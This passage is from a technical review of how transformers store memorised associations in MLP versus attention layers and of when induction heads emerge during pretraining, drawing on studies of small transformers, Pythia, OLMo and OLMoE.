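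Huang and colleagues conclude that MLPs are strictly necessary for reciting passages, but their experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. The attention heads hold 17% of the model's weights and the MLPs 35%, so the attention-only version had about half as much room to store the passages. They also compared a model that had memorised the passages with a control model that had never seen them. They fed one layer's inputs from the first model into the same layer of the control model and checked whether it still produced the next memorised token. Most layers did so more than half the time, so the two models computed much the same thing there. The layers that differed most, and so probably stored the passages, included two MLPs and two attention layers.

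Nguyen and colleagues separated the MLP and attention more directly. They trained one-layer transformers to memorise random 100-bit sequences, then trained them for another 40,000 iterations on a new set, by which time the models had forgotten the first. In the final model, they restored the MLP weights saved before the switch and kept the new attention weights. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the forgotten sequences better than chance.

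Random bit sequences share no structure that a model could use to predict them, and the final model had the same attention weights as the hybrid but only chance accuracy. The restored MLP must therefore have carried information about particular sequences. However, "better than chance" is a modest standard, and the old attention weights may have held some of the information too. Testing the opposite hybrid, with the old attention weights and the new MLP, could help show whether they did.

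Each attention head read from its own fixed set of positions, however much of the sequence the model had seen, so the MLP could reuse the same features throughout. The researchers gave the model 1,000 sequences it had never seen and trained linear classifiers to identify each sequence from the activations at one position. Classifiers using the attention outputs were right more than 80% of the time from early in training, while those using the MLP outputs stayed well below 50%. Attention thus passed on information identifying the sequence, and the MLP used it to predict the next bit.

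The researchers also copied the model every 50 iterations, froze the copy's attention and trained only its MLP on new sequences. Copies made later in training memorised more accurately. So an MLP can store new sequences while attention stays frozen, and it does so better when that attention has had more training on other sequences. However, models whose attention weights were zero throughout failed to memorise, because an MLP that receives input from only one position cannot distinguish between the many sequences that position could belong to. Fixed random mixing was enough to memorise Dong and colleagues' pairs, so memorisation may need only some way of combining the context, with learned attention making it more efficient.

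Swapping a whole MLP can work well if the model is designed for it. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) modified a one-layer transformer so that it could use a separately built MLP containing a set of facts. When they replaced this MLP with one containing different facts, the transformer gave the new answers accurately, and its loss on other tokens rose by only about 3%. An MLP can therefore be a self-contained store of facts, but this result is weak evidence about where ordinary training puts them, because the researchers designed the model to keep its facts in the MLP.

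### A tendency of joint training

The claim that still holds is that when all the parts train together, feed-forward layers tend to take over associations that hold across contexts, because they learn these associations faster and store them more efficiently than attention does. Attention can also store them, and does so when no feed-forward layer is available.

In *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took a 25-million-parameter transformer that had memorised random sequences and learned to trace a path through a graph, then trained one kind of module at a time on new random sequences. MLPs stored 2.8 bits per trained parameter, or 2.7 when the researchers trained only as many MLP weights as there were value-output weights. Value-output matrices stored 2.3 and key-query matrices 1.5. Attention matrices were better at learning a second way of searching the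 graph. Both kinds reached about 91% accuracy, while an equal number of MLP weights reached about 86%. Each kind of module could still do the other's job fairly well.

Peng and colleagues also found that the loss of recall from changing a component is a poor guide to where a memory is stored. They reset one kind of module to random values, retrained the model on a tenth of the memorised sequences, and measured how much of the rest came back. The results pointed to the MLPs as the main store and to attention as the means of access. Yet training only the value-output matrices on the second search method did more damage than training only the MLPs, leaving 19% of the memorised sequences' information intact compared with 28%. When recall fails after a component is removed, the memory may therefore be intact but inaccessible. In a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, changing the MLPs did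 more damage. After training on a code task, factual recall fell to 7% of its original level if only the MLPs had changed, and to 33% if only the value-output matrices had.

The tendency can also fail altogether. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026) found no shift from reliance on MLPs to reliance on attention during grokking, in which a network fits its training examples first and generalises to new ones much later. Even at the stage of pure memorisation, attention contributed about 0.33 bits per example more than the MLP to predictions on the training data, and the MLP did not contribute more in any of the 12 runs. The MLPs may still have held memorised information.

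The architecture makes copying depend on attention that responds to the tokens, even if the key-query weights are never trained. It doesn't similarly require statistics to be stored in feed-forward layers, and the share stored there depends on the size of each component, its learning rate and how often the data repeat an association.

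## What language models show during pretraining

Language models trained on ordinary text also learn common continuations first and copying later. They provide weaker evidence about the rest of the small-model account, because nearly all of them have MLPs and researchers cannot control which tokens a model can copy in ordinary text.

### The phase change with and without MLPs

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues ran the closest thing to a matched comparison. They trained two series of small transformers, one with only attention layers and one that also had MLPs. The models had one to six layers, with 12 heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers. Both series trained on the same text in the same order, about 10 billion tokens in total.

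With or without MLPs, every model with at least two layers went through the phase change between roughly 1 and 3 billion tokens of training, and the gain from context rose by about the same amount in both series. Olsson and colleagues describe the results as essentially the same. So the phase change does not need a feed-forward memory on real text either.

It is less clear whether MLPs change when models learn in-context copying, because the paper gives no separate figures for models with and without them. Snapshots were taken about every 50 million tokens, often enough to reveal a modest delay. But each model was trained only once, and adding MLPs roughly triples the number of weights in a layer, so a small difference would be hard to interpret. A cleaner test would train each model several times and include attention-only models with enough extra heads to match the MLP models in size.

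Changing the attention layers did shift the timing. In "smeared key" models, each head's key at position j is a learned mixture of two neighbouring keys,

$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

so a single layer can match the current token against the one before position j. One-layer models with this change went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This suggests that the wait comes partly from having to coordinate two attention layers.

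Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence that induction heads produce the gain from context:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some of the gain | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads produce most of the gain | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

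The causal evidence comes from removing one head at a time from a trained model. In an attention-only model, the logits are nearly a sum of separate contributions from the heads and the direct path, so removing a head measures its contribution fairly well. In a model with MLPs, removing a head can also disrupt later MLPs that depend on its output. For the largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, there were no removal experiments and only about 15 snapshots each.

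Removing most of the other heads from the small attention-only models increased the measured gain from context. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context, so damaging the first route makes it rely more on the second. The two routes therefore overlap on real text, which is necessary for them to compete, but a test on trained models cannot show whether learning one delayed learning the other.

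### "The" first, the name later

Chen and colleagues followed a similar overlap through the training of Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters. They wrote 100 sentences in which two people go to a store and one gives something "to" the other. The model had to predict the word after "to", which should be the receiver's name, although "the" would also be grammatical. None of the prompts contained "the", so the model could not copy it.

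From about step 10 to step 1,000, the model consistently predicted "the" and gave the two names almost equal probabilities. The receiver's name started to gain after about 500 steps, and after about 2,000 it was more probable than both the giver's name and "the". A Pythia step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so "the" became the top prediction after about 20 million tokens, and the receiver's name replaced it after about 4 billion.

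The small models predict this order, but the test is only loosely related to the bigram task. "The" is so common in English that a model might predict it after almost any word at step 10, before it has learned what usually follows "to". The receiver's name never follows "to" earlier in the sentence, so an induction head that copies the word after an earlier "to" would not produce the name. Choosing the right name takes several attention heads with different roles. Simple in-context copying may therefore have appeared before the 2,000 steps this task took.

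With a second prompt, "Madrid is located in", the model again learned the generic answer before the specific one. It predicted "the" early and "Spain" later. "Spain" is not in the prompt, so it has to come from the weights. Predictions that use the context are therefore not the only ones learned late.

### Truncating the MLPs

Chen and colleagues then applied low-rank truncation, which keeps only a matrix's strongest directions, to MLP weights in Pythia-1B. At step 14,000, it made the specific answer much more likely relative to "the":

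| Prompt | Full model | After truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver's name against "the" | 2.3 times as likely | 12.3 times as likely |
| "Spain" against "the" | 0.16 times as likely | 11.3 times as likely |

On the Madrid prompt, truncation lowered the probability of "the" from 50% to 3% and raised that of "Spain" from 8% to 30%. The MLPs of a real language model evidently hold part of its preference for generic words. Truncation changed which of two acceptable continuations came first, but the full model already contained the fact that Madrid is in Spain. It continued the prompt with "the north of Spain", and it predicted "Spain" directly when the prompt ended in "the country of".

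Results on harder problems were mixed. The prompts for GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, included one to eight worked examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after truncation.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
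| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

Truncation helped all three models with one or two examples and hurt all three with four or eight. Eight is the standard setting. Most of the gains are about one percentage point, which is within the sampling error for a test of roughly 1,300 problems. The only large gain is Phi-3's ten points with one example.

Truncation helped when the context contained one example but hurt when it contained eight. Chen and colleagues suggest that truncation helps the model reason from the context by removing misleading associations, but if that were the main effect, it should also help with eight examples. Another possibility is that one example doesn't make clear what kind of answer is expected, so weakening the model's generic tendencies helps, while eight examples do make it clear and truncation only removes useful knowledge.

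### Predicting when induction heads emerge

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives a formula for when induction heads emerge. It covers 35 models. Six are Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and the other 29 were trained for the study on web text, at 50, 125 and 350 million parameters, with different batch and context sizes. The paper measures how strongly each model's best head attends to the right position on repeated random text, and defines emergence as the point where this score begins to rise steeply.

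With B sequences per update and C tokens per sequence, the number of updates U and the number of tokens N at that point are approximately

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad N = U\,B\,C = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

Doubling the context length reduces the number of updates needed for induction heads to form by 35% but raises the number of tokens needed by 30%. So the finding that induction heads form earlier with longer contexts holds only when time is measured in updates. The formula gives about 46 million tokens for a batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens. It gives about 0.8 billion tokens, or 400 updates, for Pythia, which uses batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens.

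The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986, partly because both contain the factor BC, which varies several thousandfold between models. In a harder test, predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula still explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

The formula may not carry over to every training set-up. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models with contexts of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per update. For these settings the formula gives roughly 0.4 billion tokens, but the phase change came at 1 to 3 billion. The learning rate was still rising during the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may explain some of the difference.

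### Model size and memory capacity

The formula has no term for model size. When the researchers added one, its exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.125. A model 100 times as large would need 45% fewer updates at the low end of that interval and 78% more at the high end. The data therefore rule out a strong effect of size but not a moderate one. Pythia's public checkpoints are also sparse at this stage, going from step 256 to 512 and then to 1,000.

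If feed-forward memory competes with copying and its capacity sets the timing, larger models should learn to copy later, because their MLPs can absorb more of the error that trains the attention heads. The 350-million-parameter model has about 200 million MLP weights, roughly twenty times as many as the 50-million-parameter model, but its induction heads did not emerge clearly later. This is indirect evidence against capacity as the main influence on timing, because the researchers did not measure what the MLPs had stored.

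The result also concerns only the capacity of feed-forward memory. Every model had MLPs, so it doesn't show whether having such a memory at all changes when induction heads emerge. They may emerge before even the smallest model's memory is full, in which case extra capacity would make no difference. Larger models may also memorise and learn to copy faster, and the two effects could cancel.

Another explanation is that the models trained on their web text only once, so they had little chance to memorise particular passages. Their early memories were probably mostly common bigrams and similar statistics, which would compete only weakly with copying at any model size.

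### How often and how reliably bigrams repeat

Induction heads depended strongly on repetition in the training data. In one experiment, researchers kept the context at 64 tokens and varied the share of training passages with a repeated bigram. More repetition made the heads develop faster and end up stronger, but it did not clearly change when they started to emerge. When only 30% of passages had repeated bigrams, no induction heads formed.

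*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* defines two quantities to control repetition more precisely. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. *Reliability* is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran off", three of the ten tokens are repeats: the second and third "the" and the second "cat". Only the third "the" is followed by a token that also followed an earlier occurrence, "cat", so the frequency is 0.3 and the reliability is one third.

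The researchers generated text from the bigram statistics of web pages, set both quantities for the second half of each sequence, and trained 60 models on different combinations. Induction heads formed when reliability was above roughly

$$0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

For induction heads to form, reliability has to be about 37% when one token in ten is a repeat and about 89% when one in a hundred is. At 10% reliability, they never formed, even when nine tokens in ten were repeats.

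The number of repeated bigrams is therefore not enough to predict whether induction heads form. A frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1 and a frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 both produce 9 repeated bigrams per 100 tokens, but induction heads formed only in the second case. A head that copies after every repeated token would be right 10% of the time in the first case and 90% of the time in the second.

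Another experiment gives evidence on whether stored bigrams help copying. The researchers generated data in which the next token did not depend on the current one, apart from the repetition they imposed, so there were no global bigram statistics to learn. By the attention measure, no induction heads formed, even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9. Induction heads always formed when the data had the same repetition and ordinary bigram structure.

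This could mean that learning bigrams helps a model start to copy. But the data without bigram structure were also much less predictable, and other measures showed partial copying in some of these models. The Markov-chain models of Edelman and colleagues formed induction heads with no fixed bigrams, so models don't always need stored bigrams to form them.

### Removing the reward for copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* tests the role of repetition by training two 1-billion-parameter models with Pythia's settings. One model's loss excluded every token that completed a bigram already seen in the same context, or 31.7% of all tokens. That model could still learn bigram statistics from first occurrences, but copying did not lower its loss.

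At step 5,000, the ordinary model completed repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time and the modified one 13.3%. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, reached 93.5%, so the smaller amount of training data did not cause the loss of copying. In the ordinary model, the share of attention that 12 of the 128 heads gave to the right position rose abruptly to more than 80%. Only one head in the modified model reached that level, and it did so gradually.

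So learning bigrams does not by itself produce a phase change. But the comparison exaggerates the effect of only removing the reward for copying, because training also discouraged copying. In the tokens that still counted towards the loss, the correct next token was never one that had followed the current token before, so copying was always wrong. Consistent with this, six of the ten heads with the strongest induction-like attention lowered the probability of the token they attended to.

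The experiment also shows that the phase change Olsson and colleagues observed was largely an abrupt improvement in literal copying, and that other kinds of in-context learning can develop without it. When the researchers considered only tokens that copying could not predict, the gain from context no longer jumped, even in the ordinary model. The modified model did about as well as the ordinary one on tasks such as naming a country's capital after a few examples with other countries (19.5% correct on average over 34 tasks, against 20.6%).

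### Three models with a billion parameters

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared Pythia 1B with two models from another family, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Xu lists the training data as the Pile (web pages, books, papers and code) for Pythia and DCLM (filtered web text) for the other two. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 64 alternative feed-forward networks in place of each MLP. It uses eight of them for each token, so it uses only 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time.

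Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the correct position was at least 50 times its average attention to the other positions. The table lists the first checkpoint with at least three such heads and the checkpoint examined before it.

| Model | Previous checkpoint | At least three induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1.1 billion tokens | 6 billion tokens |
| OLMo 1B | 10 billion tokens | 23 billion tokens |
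| OLMoE 1B-7B | none | 20 billion tokens |

The difference in timing between Pythia and OLMo is larger than the gaps between checkpoints, but it depends on the milestone. OLMo ended training with only three induction heads, so three is a demanding milestone for it. It already had two of them at 10 billion tokens, and Pythia had two of its final three at 6 billion. If the milestone is two heads, the gaps between checkpoints are wide enough that both models could have reached it at the same time. The models differ in architecture as well as data, and each was trained only once, so the comparison is consistent with an effect of training data on timing but cannot isolate one.

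OLMoE already had induction heads at its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, so they may have formed earlier. OLMo, which trained on the same kind of data, formed them somewhere between 10 and 23 billion tokens. OLMoE has several times as many feed-forward parameters as OLMo, so a much larger feed-forward memory did not cause a long delay.

For Pythia-1B, the separate studies give a consistent timeline:

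| Step | Tokens | Event |
|---|---|---|
| about 10 | 0.02 billion | "the" becomes the usual prediction after "to" |
| about 400 | 0.8 billion | the formula predicts that induction heads begin to emerge |
| 500 | 1.0 billion | the receiver's name starts to become more likely |
| 512 | 1.1 billion | the strongest final induction head attends to the right position 4 times as strongly as to others |
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | the receiver's name overtakes "the" |
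| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | the same head attends to the right position 172 times as strongly |

The timeline also explains why estimates of when induction heads form vary so much. The formula predicts when the rise starts, whereas a head passes Xu's threshold only once it has become strong.

Models then keep the ability to copy, but the heads responsible for it change. In each of Xu's three models, of all the heads in either the first or the final set of induction heads, only about a third were in both. Removing three of Pythia's early heads just after they formed cut accuracy on a copying test by 10 percentage points. By the end of training, these heads attended mostly to the first token of the text, and removing them made no difference. One of OLMoE's early heads had switched to attending to the earlier occurrence of the current token, and removing it still reduced accuracy by 3 points. Tracing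 a finished model's copying heads back through training can therefore miss some of the heads that first did the copying.
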